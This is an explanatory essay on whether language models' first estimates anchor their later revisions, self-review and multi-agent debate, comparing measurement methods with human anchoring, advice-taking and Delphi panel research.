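# Do first estimates anchor language models when they revise their answers or deliberate in groups?

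## When a first estimate biases a later one, and how to tell

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to a number heard or stated earlier. Psychologists have documented it in people since the 1970s. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make estimates, forecasts and risk ratings too, and developers often have them reconsider an answer or discuss it with other models before settling on a final one. Does a model's first figure bias its later ones in the same way?

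Suppose a language model sees a photograph of a glass jar full of small plastic disks and estimates that it holds 240. It answers 250 when asked to reconsider. The jar holds 410. These figures are invented, but the task comes from *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, in which Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) gave three small commercial models 14 photographs of jars holding between 38 and 589 disks.

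Whether the 240 anchored the 250 depends on what was in the model's context, meaning the instructions, the question and the conversation so far. If somebody deletes the line with 240 from the context, the model has no other record of it. A fresh context is a new session that contains the task but none of the earlier conversation. The model writes by sampling, which means it gives every possible next word or word fragment a probability and draws one at random, so it can estimate 240 in one session and 270 in another from the same photograph.

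Earlier answers enter the context in a few standard ways. In self-revision, the same model receives the question, its previous answer and an instruction to improve it, with no outside feedback, as in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026). In multi-agent debate, several model instances answer a question, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. For example, in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) arranged three instances in a ring, so that each saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, and ran five rounds of revision. In a Delphi panel, participants are kept apart and give anonymous estimates over several rounds, with a summary of the group's answers shown to them between rounds. This design is meant partly to limit the influence of early opinions.

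### Why staying close is not yet a bias

A model asked to reconsider a good first estimate should keep it. If the jar held 245 disks, 250 would be a good estimate. The request to reconsider adds no evidence about the jar, so a model that changed its answer to 600 would be behaving worse than one that kept 250.

Two answers may also agree because they come from the same model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 529 Fermi questions (rough-estimate problems with numerical answers) to 15 open-weight models. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into a part shared by all of a model's answers to a question and a part that varied between answers. For the median model, the shared part made up 90.6% of the variance in error, even though each answer was generated without any of the others in context. Two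 separate sessions therefore tend to miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, so a session without the 240 might well have produced 250 too.

That share is probably lower for jars, because the Fermi answers run from tiny fractions to astronomically large numbers, and a model can be far off on some of them every time. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a share of 0.763 on a set of questions about counting objects in containers, but the figure is imprecise because the set had only 15 questions. The models they tested were also fairly small and ran with extended reasoning switched off.

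An anchor is a number or answer present before a judgement that pulls the judgement towards itself more than its information warrants. A final answer close to an earlier number is therefore not enough to show anchoring, and an improvement in accuracy is not enough to rule it out. After Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues let their models discuss each jar, every model revised with its own first estimate and the whole discussion in view, and the average squared error (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 0.230 to 0.159. But a model that moves from 240 to 300 when the discussion justified 380 has improved and still moved too little. Because every model could see its first estimate when revising, we cannot tell from these data how far it would have moved without it.

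### Three different pulls

An outside anchor comes from the question, a user, a document or another agent. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asked how many it has. In another prompt, they mentioned that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked what a pelican weighs. The slot machine's number gives no information about a pelican's weight, so any shift in the answer towards 114 is bias.

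Commitment is a model's tendency to stick with an answer because it has already given it. Its distinguishing sign is choice-supportive bias, which is greater confidence in an answer merely because one has chosen it. Commitment depends less on the answer's content than on whose answer it appears to be.

A latent prior is the answer a model tends towards because of its training, whether or not it has stated it. It affects estimates even in a fresh context. In the Fermi study, all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones without having seen an earlier figure, with the typical crossover at about two million. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, found something similar when five models answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and then revised. The revised explanations were closer than the originals to what the same model typically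 wrote without seeing a first answer, as measured in a numerical representation of meaning, while human revisions showed no such shift.

Pokharel and Dantu studied the latent prior through debate. They fitted an equation in which each model instance moves partly towards its neighbour and partly towards a "hidden anchor", a fixed position that never appears in its stated answers. The evidence for this anchor is thin outside one model. For Llama-3.1-70B, anchors fitted on some debates explained a fair part of the movement in others (an R² of 0.44, against about 0.05 for equations without the anchor). Adding the anchors did not improve predictions on average for Qwen3-32B, and made them much worse for gpt-oss-20b. Pokharel and Dantu also inferred the anchors from the models' outputs and did not look for them inside the networks.

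Commitment and a latent prior can have opposite effects on a second estimate. If the first estimate of 240 was unusually low and the model usually answers nearer 330, commitment keeps the second estimate close to 240 while the latent prior moves it toward 330.

The phrase "hidden prior" blurs this distinction because people use it for both a latent prior and an earlier estimate deliberately withheld from whoever makes the next one. "Hidden estimate" is a better name for the latter. Hiding an estimate keeps it out of the context and so removes its influence, but doesn't change the latent prior.

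### Putting numbers on the pull

The anchoring index, which the psychologists Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995, compares answers given under a high anchor with answers given under a low one:

anchoring index = (estimate under high anchor − estimate under low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means full adoption of the anchors. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6. They took the absolute value of the index, so a model that moves away from the anchors scores as if it had moved towards them.

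For quantities that vary by multiples, logarithms make more sense, since they treat doubling and halving as moves of equal size. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used this version and set the anchors at the true value times 1.5 and divided by 1.5. If the truth is 100, the anchors are 150 and 66.7. Suppose the model answers 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one:

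(ln 110 − ln 95) ÷ (ln 150 − ln 66.7) = 0.147 ÷ 0.810 ≈ 0.18

The ordinary formula also gives 0.18 here because the anchors are close together. With anchors of 10 and 1,000 and answers of 50 and 200, the ordinary formula gives 0.15 and the logarithmic formula gives 0.30. Figures from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

Moving towards a number can be sensible if it comes from a reliable source, so a high index is not always a fault. Jhang presented the same numbers either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable reference source. Movement towards the random number is clearer evidence of bias, and the gap between the two indices shows how well a model distinguishes the sources.

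Weight of advice suits cases where there is a first estimate, then someone else's figure, then a final answer:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a model's first estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and the final answer is 120, the model has moved 20 of the 60 points toward the advice, a weight of 0.33. That is too much if the adviser is guessing, but too little if the adviser is as accurate as the model and their errors are independent, because the best combination is then the midpoint.

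Researchers often adjust this ratio before averaging it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study with human participants, reports a version that leaves out cases where the advice was within five units of the first estimate and limits all values to the range from 0 to 1. With language models, limiting the values discards real information. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, applied the same formula without this limit to eight small models that stated their confidence in a claim and then received another participant's. Between 4.7% and 24.2% of the weights were negative, depending on the model, meaning the answer moved away from the other participant's.

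Some of those negative weights may not be reactions to the other participant. Models shift their stated confidence even when they see no other opinion, so Dhayalkar also ran a control in which the prompt said only "Please reconsider your estimate". Suppose a model starts at 50% and would move to 60% if simply asked to reconsider. It is then shown another participant's estimate of 20% and answers 55%. The formula gives −0.17, which looks like repulsion, but the answer is five points lower than it would have been without the advice.

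The third measure is a benchmark for how far a model ought to move. An ideal Bayesian observer is a calculation that combines initial confidence with new evidence by Bayes' rule. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used it with questions that have two possible answers, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They read the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, then told it what a second model, of stated accuracy, had answered. (The second model did not exist.)

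Suppose the answering model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. If the model is right, such an adviser opposes it 30% of the time; if it is wrong, 70% of the time. The confidence it should have left is

(0.75 × 0.30) ÷ (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.225 ÷ 0.400 ≈ 56%

The model should therefore lose 19 points of confidence but narrowly keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to 87.5%. The model should switch to the adviser's answer only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's own confidence. A model that is still at 70% after the disagreement has adjusted too little, and one that falls to 30% has adjusted too much.

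The 56% figure is a useful but approximate benchmark, because the calculation assumes that the two models' errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful here, since the prompt described the adviser as trained on exactly the same data, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found that even different models tend to err on the same questions in the same direction.

### Hide it, replace it, or give it another author

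Experimenters can't tell from any of these measures alone which pull is at work. To find out, they change one thing about the first answer and keep the rest of the task the same.

The simplest change is to hide it. In the jar example, someone could run twenty fresh sessions with the same photograph. If they average 245, the model lands there anyway and the 250 is no sign of anchoring. If they average 330, the 240 was a low draw, and the visible figure kept the second answer about 80 disks below where it would otherwise have fallen. Kumaran and colleagues hid the model's answer by putting "xx" in its place, and in some conditions blanked out the advice as well. With both gone, any change of answer comes from random sampling or from sensitivity to small differences in wording, which gives a noise level for reading the other conditions. (With its answer visible, their main model changed its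 mind much less often.)

Hiding the first answer works best when that answer is just a number. If the model reached it through a long calculation, hiding it may also remove useful work, so a model that sees the answer could be right to stay close to it.

Replacing a model's first answer tests whether it will stick with whatever it appears to have said. Dhayalkar wrote a confidence level, anywhere from 5% to 95%, into the model's own side of the conversation and then asked for an updated one. With both high and low planted answers, researchers can compute an anchoring index for a model's own statements, which they can't do with a single genuine first estimate. Kumaran and colleagues used replacement to check for plain copying. They asked which of two numbers was even, a question their model always got right, and inserted the wrong answer as its own. The model usually corrected it, so it was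 at least processing the question again. But a model that moves away from a planted figure may be either responding to evidence or returning to its latent prior.

Relabelling tests whether a first answer's pull comes from anchoring or commitment by keeping the answer in the prompt but attributing it to another model. If the pull remains, it is ordinary anchoring on a visible answer, whereas if it disappears, it was the model's commitment to its own answer. In Kumaran and colleagues' version, it disappeared. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) also reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. Apparent authorship can also make models more likely to change their answers. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read an argument for changing their current answer, either unsigned or described as their own work from an earlier session.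 The self label raised the rate of changed answers in all seven, by 7.1 percentage points on average.

These details of wording can determine what an experiment can detect. Tao and colleagues ran a hide comparison between revising an answer and answering afresh, but their revision prompt described the model's earlier answer as "another annotator's". That label may have removed most of the model's commitment to the answer before the test began, so the movement they saw towards a latent prior is weak evidence that models lack such commitment when they are told an answer is their own.

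*Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues that a model's first output anchors any review in the same conversation. It proposes that the model instead review its work in a new session that contains only the finished text and no mention of who wrote it. This removes the earlier conversation and the information about authorship, but any figure in the text can still act as an outside anchor.

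## Human experiments on first numbers and the revision of one's own estimate

People cannot delete a number from memory as a programmer can delete a line from a model's context, so psychologists usually give different people different numbers at random and compare the groups' estimates. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Dividing the 20-point difference between the medians by the 55-point difference between the wheel numbers gives an anchoring index of about 0.36. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce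 the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman's second study gave participants no outside number. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, and the correct answer is 40,320. Five seconds is too short to finish the multiplication, so Tversky and Kahneman supposed that the students worked out the first few steps and extrapolated. After four numbers, the running product is 1,680 in the descending order and 24 in the ascending order. The gap between the groups is better evidence of anchoring than the fact that both estimated far too low. The two problems differed only in their order, while the low estimates might just mean that people underestimate how fast products grow.

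Tversky and Kahneman also thought that people anchor on their own best guess when they state how uncertain they are. In most of the studies they reviewed, people gave ranges that should have contained the truth 98% of the time, but it fell outside them about 30% of the time. If people start from a best guess and move too little in each direction, their ranges will be too narrow. Overconfidence could also make ranges too narrow, so these results are weaker evidence of anchoring than the blackboard study.

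### Two explanations, both in some trouble

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust insufficiently: they start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Someone who finds anything between 20% and 50% plausible for the share of UN members that are African countries would adjust up from 10% and stop near 20%, or down from 65% and stop near 50%.

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed selective accessibility instead. To decide whether a quantity is above or below the anchor, people consider whether it might equal the anchor. This brings to mind facts that fit, which are then the easiest to recall when they make their own estimate. A person asked whether New York's average annual temperature is above or below 102°F thinks of hot days. In Bahník and Strack's *Overlap of Accessible Information Undermines the Anchoring Effect* (2016),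 a high anchor for the annual temperature raised people's estimates of the winter temperature but not of the summer temperature. That fits the theory, since a question about summer makes people think of hot days anyway.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. More time and effort should help if people stop adjusting too soon. If the anchor has instead brought one-sided facts to mind, they need facts that point the other way.

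Epley and Gilovich argued that each explanation applies to a different kind of anchor. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), they studied questions that lead people to produce an anchor themselves. Most people asked for the freezing point of vodka think of 0°C, know that it is too high, and go down until they reach a temperature that seems plausible. Because they already know the anchor is wrong, they have no reason to look for facts that support it. When an experimenter supplies the number, they must first consider whether it could be right. Epley and Gilovich later reported that warnings and payment for accuracy reduced the effect of self-generated anchors but not of supplied ones.

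That distinction has not held up well. In *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, Röseler and colleagues (2024) ran three replications with 657 people in total and found anchoring of both kinds. Neither kind depended on whether people had been warned, had a second task, or enjoyed effortful thinking. The distinction also applies poorly to revising estimates. Someone who starts from 0°C knows it is wrong, but someone who has just estimated that a jar holds 240 disks believes that number is at least roughly right. A sincere first estimate is self-generated, but a person may defend it with supporting facts, as they might a number from outside.

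Both general explanations of anchoring have also failed direct tests, so psychologists are much surer that it happens than of why it happens. If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect in four studies with 898 people. Harris and colleagues (2019) reported failures to replicate one of the key results behind selective accessibility. The results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, fit adjustment, or an account based on noise in people's judgements, better than selective accessibility. In that experiment, a distracting mental load increased anchoring, contrary to the replications of Epley and Gilovich.

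### How large the effect is, and where it disappears

Psychologists usually express the size of an anchoring effect as the gap between two groups' average answers, in standard deviations (*d* or *g*). Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 effects and found an average of 0.825. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means the typical answer in the high-anchor group is higher than about 80% of answers in the low-anchor group.

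Journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones, and Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias in this literature. The average effect stayed large after they corrected for it, but such corrections rest on assumptions about which studies went unpublished. Large replications that are published regardless of their results are therefore a useful check. The *Many Labs Replication Project* (Klein et al., 2014) tested four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring questions, such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, in 36 samples totaling 6,344 people. Every sample showed a statistically significant effect on every question. The average effects ranged from 1.17 to 2.42, all larger than the original 0.93.

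Those effect sizes probably overstate the bias. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people whether each quantity was above or below the anchor, but the replication dropped that question and gave people the anchor as information. Someone who knows little about Chicago could reasonably use that information in their estimate.

The effect also varies a lot between studies. In Schley and Weingarten's analysis, about 94% of the variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance. In law, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues found an average effect of 0.91 in studies that compared two anchors and 0.58 in studies that compared an anchor with none. The first figure would be expected to be larger because two anchors pull estimates in opposite directions. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for something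 and found a moderate effect, weaker than early experiments had suggested.

Numbers that people happen to see nearby have little or no effect on their estimates. An early study had suggested that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks and colleagues, 2020) found no reliable effect of this kind in three studies, although ordinary anchoring questions did shift participants' estimates. A similar test in *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) found an effect size of 0.04, compared with 0.30 in the study it replicated. Schley and Weingarten also found weaker or absent effects for random numbers, so the famous wheel-of-fortune experiment is a poor guide to typical anchoring.

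A person's own first estimate looks much more like the anchors that work, because it concerns the right quantity and the person has thought about it and has some reason to believe it. If it acts as an anchor at all, it should have a strong effect. The experiments above cannot show whether it acts as one, because the experimenters chose the numbers.

People who resist anchors are also hard to identify. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues used more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that tests of individual susceptibility give unstable results.

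### Estimating the same task three times

Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019), in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, ran three rounds in which 93 people estimated how long a dull task would take and then did it. The task was to judge whether inequalities between two-digit numbers were true or false, and it ended after 400 correct answers. Participants had no watches, phones or visible clocks, and nobody told them how long they had taken. An exact estimate earned 4.50 Australian dollars, and each second of error reduced this by five cents, down to zero.

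Before the first round only, one group had to say whether the task would take more or less than 3 minutes. Another group answered the same question about 20 minutes, and a control group of 27 people answered neither. Lorko and colleagues later split the control group into people with low first estimates and people with high ones. All figures below are medians in seconds.

| Group | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate | Actual time, third round |
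|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about 3 minutes | 330 | 345 | 420 | 571 |
| Asked about 20 minutes | 890 | 870 | 780 | 617 |
| Control, all | 480 | 600 | 550 | 571 |
| Control, low first estimate | 330 | 430 | 420 | 606 |
| Control, high first estimate | 800 | 810 | 710 | 569 |

The anchoring question still affected estimates after people had done the task twice. The anchoring index, computed from these medians, was 0.55 in the first round and 0.35 in the third. One participant who had seen the 3-minute question estimated 150 seconds for the first round and 180 for each of the next two, then guessed afterwards that the last round had taken 200. Each round had taken this person around 600 seconds.

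Lorko and colleagues call the pattern in the last two rows self-anchoring. People who started with low or high estimates stayed that way, although both halves worked at about the same speed. But nobody assigned the first estimates at random. Some people may have a poor sense of time, or a habit of optimism, and would have given a low third estimate even if they had never stated a first one. This is the human version of the latent prior, and the experiment can't rule it out because it has no condition without a first estimate. The gap between the halves did narrow from 470 seconds to 290, but some narrowing would happen anyway, because part of the difference between groups selected for low and high scores is luck that doesn't carry over to later estimates.

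The groups with anchoring questions give firmer evidence that an early number can still affect people's estimates after they gain new experience. Participants were randomly assigned to see either 3 minutes or 20, so temperament can't easily explain why their estimates still differed two rounds later. It is unclear whether participants remembered the number in the question or whether the question shaped their first estimate, which then shaped the next two.

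Participants also had reason to give their earlier estimates some weight, since they only vaguely remembered how long the task had felt. Lorko and colleagues judged that people usually noticed whether their estimates had been too high or too low but underestimated the size of the error. The researchers expected anchoring to disappear if participants were told their actual times, so they left out this feedback, and their experiment does not test whether it would have that effect.

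### Taking advice after committing to an answer

In judge-adviser experiments, a person makes an estimate, sees somebody else's and then gives a final answer. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used questions about the dates of historical events. They found that people gave their own first estimates more weight than the adviser's, which they called egocentric discounting. Participants also learned to discount poor advisers more heavily. Across this literature, the weight of advice is typically around 0.3, meaning that people move about 30% of the way from their first estimate to the adviser's.

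A weight of 0.3 looks stubborn when the adviser is just as accurate, since the midpoint is then usually best. The cost of falling short of it is smaller than one might think, though. Give each person an average squared error of 1, with independent errors. Ignoring the advice leaves an error of 1 and going to the midpoint leaves 0.5. A weight of 0.3 leaves

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

which captures 84% of the possible improvement.

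But few people move 30% of the way each time. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that people often keep their own estimate entirely and at other times average the two. Someone who ignores the advice on 40% of questions and averages on the other 60% also has an average weight of 0.3. Their average error is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the same average weight can come from a habit that produces much larger errors.

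Researchers disagree about whether discounting advice is a bias. Yaniv and Kleinberger explain it by the fact that people can inspect the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's. Others attribute it to people's inflated views of their own ability. A third possibility is that the first estimate acts as an anchor, which experimenters can test by showing people the advice before they form an estimate.

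Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation can justify giving advice an average weight below one half even when the adviser is as accurate as you are. Suppose you know half the topics well, with a squared error of 0.1, and the other half badly, with a squared error of 1.9. Your adviser has the same average error of 1, but you can't tell which topics they know. The best weight for the advice is your own error divided by the sum of the two errors, which is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9%, on the topics you know and 1.9 ÷ 2.9, or 66%, on the others. The average is about 37%. These numbers are invented and fairly extreme, but the example shows that a low average weight alone is poor evidence of bias. It would be better evidence if people gave advice little weight on the questions they knew least about.

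### When a second guess adds something

People can also improve an estimate by averaging it with a second guess of their own. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Some made a second guess immediately and others made one three weeks later, and none had known they would be asked again. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. With an immediate second guess, the gain was about a tenth of the gain from averaging with another person's answer. After three weeks, it was about a third.

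A little arithmetic explains why the delay might matter. Split a person's squared error into a part that recurs every time they answer, B, and a part that varies from one guess to the next, V. If the varying parts of the two guesses have a correlation of r, the average of the two has an expected squared error of

B + V × (1 + r) ÷ 2

If B and V are both 50, a single guess has an error of 100. Averaging two guesses whose varying parts are unrelated reduces the error to 75. If the second guess is anchored on the first and r is 0.8, the average has an error of 95, and if the person repeats the first number, the error stays at 100. Anchoring on a first estimate can therefore remove most or all of the benefit of a second guess, even when it makes neither guess worse. Averaging with another person's guess usually helps more because the two people's recurring errors are partly different, so it reduces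 B as well.

Vul and Pashler's result fits this picture, since people forget their first answers over three weeks. But three weeks also give people time to learn something new or see the question differently, so the result isn't a clean test of forgetting. The same formula implies that averaging two entirely separate answers from the language models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's Fermi study would remove at most about 5% of the error, if 90.6% of it recurs.

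Waiting three weeks is often impractical. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get a more independent second guess straight away. They told people to assume that their first estimate of a historical date was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and then make a new estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by about 4%. People who answered again without these instructions gained almost nothing from averaging.

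White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the data with other measures of accuracy and found equal improvement in the two groups. Many people who simply answered again had repeated their first number exactly, and Herzog and Hertwig's measure of the gain was sensitive to how often that happened. Herzog and Hertwig defended their method in a reply. The instruction seems to have made people less likely to repeat their first number, but it is less certain that it made their averaged answers more accurate. A second guess can be further from the first without containing better information.

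### Warnings and training

The instruction to doubt one's first estimate resembles "consider the opposite", a remedy for outside anchors in which people list reasons the number might be wrong. In some experiments it has reduced anchoring but not eliminated it. Plain warnings reduce anchoring less. In a software estimation study by Aranda and Easterbrook (2005), a project description included a guess of two months from someone who admitted to having no experience with software. The developers' estimates still moved strongly towards two months.

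Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, tested a workshop of two to three hours on biases in judgement, including anchoring, which is a more thorough intervention than a warning. They combined data from 410 developers in seven countries, 118 of whom had just attended the workshop. Some developers said whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project, and others said whether they had written fewer than 200 lines per hour. All then estimated their actual hourly output.

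Across all 410 developers, the two anchors produced a gap of 1.19 standard deviations between estimates. Among developers without the workshop, the median estimate was 100 lines per hour after the high anchor and 10 after the low one. With the workshop, the medians were 30 and 10, a smaller gap but still a threefold difference.

The abstract also gives a figure of 0.72 for the developers who attended the workshop. In the body of the paper, this is the difference between developers who did and did not attend, measured across both anchors, though the abstract makes it easy to misread as the anchoring that remained.

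Developers were randomly assigned to anchors, but not to the workshop. Shepperd and colleagues compared the workshop attendees with developers from an earlier series of experiments. Because average estimates varied greatly by country, from about 15 lines per hour in the United Kingdom to 75 in Nepal, they excluded the United Kingdom, Nepal and Vietnam from the comparison. This left 272 developers, but other differences between the companies may remain.

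Another possible explanation is that the workshop, which also covered over-optimism and overconfidence, persuaded developers to claim less output whichever anchor they had seen. Estimates of 100 could fall much further than estimates of 10, so a general reduction in claims would narrow the gap much as resistance to anchors would. Nobody knew the developers' true output either, so 30 lines per hour is not necessarily more accurate than 100.

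Earlier training studies that Shepperd and colleagues reviewed gave mixed results. One programme modestly reduced several biases, including anchoring, while another for people in the oil and gas industry reduced overconfidence but not anchoring. The preregistered metastudy of 1,968 people is stronger evidence that debiasing can help, because it manipulated the remedy experimentally. But both the metastudy and the developer study used anchors supplied by the experimenters, so neither shows whether training would reduce anchoring on a person's own first estimate. The developers also answered right after the workshop, and Shepperd and colleagues caution that the benefit may not last.

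## Human Delphi panels and discussion groups

Averaging several people's estimates helps less when they hear each other's figures before settling on their own, because their mistakes become more alike. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, devised the Delphi method to let experts learn from one another while limiting this problem.

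Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the method's aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Their panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel estimated how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The exercise could show that experts converge, but not that their consensus is accurate, because nobody could check the answer.

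### The procedure

In a Delphi panel, an organiser sends every panellist the same questionnaire, and each answers privately. The organiser then sends back the median and the quartiles (the two figures that bound the middle half of the answers) without naming anyone. Panellists read this summary and answer again, repeating the process for a set number of rounds. The panel's answer is usually the median of the last round, so the panellists don't have to agree on it.

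*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. Panellists whose answers fall outside the middle half of the panel's answers are invited to defend or reconsider them.

These rules are meant to correct the faults of meetings. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) argues that the person who talks most sways the group, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Anonymous questionnaires remove that advantage. Controlled feedback cuts out talk that has more to do with people's interests than with the problem, and taking a median counts dissenters' answers without pressing them to agree.

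### Where a panel picks up its anchors

Anonymity keeps panellists from knowing who gave a number, but they still see the number. If a briefing mentions last year's figure, for example, every panellist sees it before the first round. They then answer independently of one another, but their answers all depend on the briefing, so averaging can't cancel an error they all took from it. Leaving figures out also has a drawback, since a RAND experiment found that supplying relevant facts with the questions improved the answers.

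The group's median is another possible anchor. In Dalkey's experiments, the further people's answers were from the median, the more likely they were to change them, at least at the distances where most answers lay. Many more people moved exactly to the nearest quartile than a general drift towards the middle would produce, which suggests that they were adopting a number they had been shown. Helmer-Hirschberg's rule could add to the effect, because panellists can avoid defending an answer by moving it inside the range.

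But the median also contains information, and panellists would be wrong to ignore it. Suppose you see the average of four other people's estimates, and all five of you are equally accurate with unrelated errors. You should give each estimate equal weight, which means moving 80% of the way from your own figure to their average.

Many participants saw this kind of average in an experiment that Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. When revisions that moved away from the average or overshot it are excluded, participants in the networks moved 37% of the way toward it in the first revision and 26% in the second. Both figures are close to the typical weight of 0.3 that people give a single adviser, even though an average of several people's estimates should get more weight.

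People may therefore stay too close to their own first estimate even as the group converges. The experiment can't show that *stating* the estimate caused this, because every participant stated one before seeing anyone else's.

### Why agreement can grow without accuracy

Suppose five panellists estimate the number of disks in the jar, which holds 410. The organiser tells them that their median estimate is 270, and each of them moves halfway towards it.

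| Round | Estimates | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180, 240, 270, 330, 480 | 270 | 300 |
| Second | 225, 255, 270, 300, 375 | 270 | 285 |

The range has halved, from 300 disks to 150, but the median is still 140 disks too low and the mean has become less accurate. The range also no longer includes the true number, as it did after the first round, so anyone who used it to judge the panel's uncertainty would now rule out the right answer.

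The panellists have nevertheless improved as individuals, with their average error falling from 138 disks to 125. An identity that Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, used in their analysis explains how this can happen:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Subtracting it from the average squared error of the individuals gives the squared error of the group's mean, which is 22,540 − 10,440 = 12,100 in the first round and 18,235 − 2,610 = 15,625 in the second. The individuals' errors shrank, but diversity shrank by more. So even if an experiment finds that people became more accurate after seeing each other's estimates, the group's combined answer may be no better than before.

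Dalkey pointed out that the median can't change unless somebody's estimate crosses it. If all five panellists had adopted the median of 270, they would have agreed perfectly, but the group's answer would have stayed the same.

### Delphi against averages and meetings

When the correct answers are known, a Delphi exercise can show whether feedback improves on the first-round median, which is the result of asking everyone once. Dalkey's team ran 11 such experiments, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. They asked almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After one round of feedback, the median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, further away on 51 and unchanged on 80.

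A split of 89 to 51 is unlikely to be luck, and losses didn't outnumber gains in any of the 11 groups. But the errors shrank only slightly. When the first median was already very accurate, feedback tended to make it worse, so ideally those questions would skip the second round. An organiser who doesn't know the answers can't easily tell which questions those are.

The comparison with meetings rests on less data. Two groups of five graduate students answered 20 questions, alternating between methods. On each question, one group held a structured discussion while the other filled in four rounds of questionnaires. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and the discussions on 7. If both methods were equally likely to be more accurate on each question, the questionnaires would still do better on at least 13 of the 20 about 13% of the time, so this is weak evidence by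 itself.

In another of these experiments, 23 people went through a round of feedback and then talked in groups of two or three. Feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. The discussion that followed improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate than groups that worked however they liked on 13 indices and less accurate on two. When the Delphi groups then met to agree on some of their answers, seven of nine answers got worse. For the other groups, meetings improved six of nine answers. Discussion may therefore do more harm once people have exchanged estimates.

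Later reviewers mostly favored Delphi. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) cites a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi panels usually beat both averages of one-time estimates and ordinary discussion groups. However, a count of wins doesn't show how large the improvements were.

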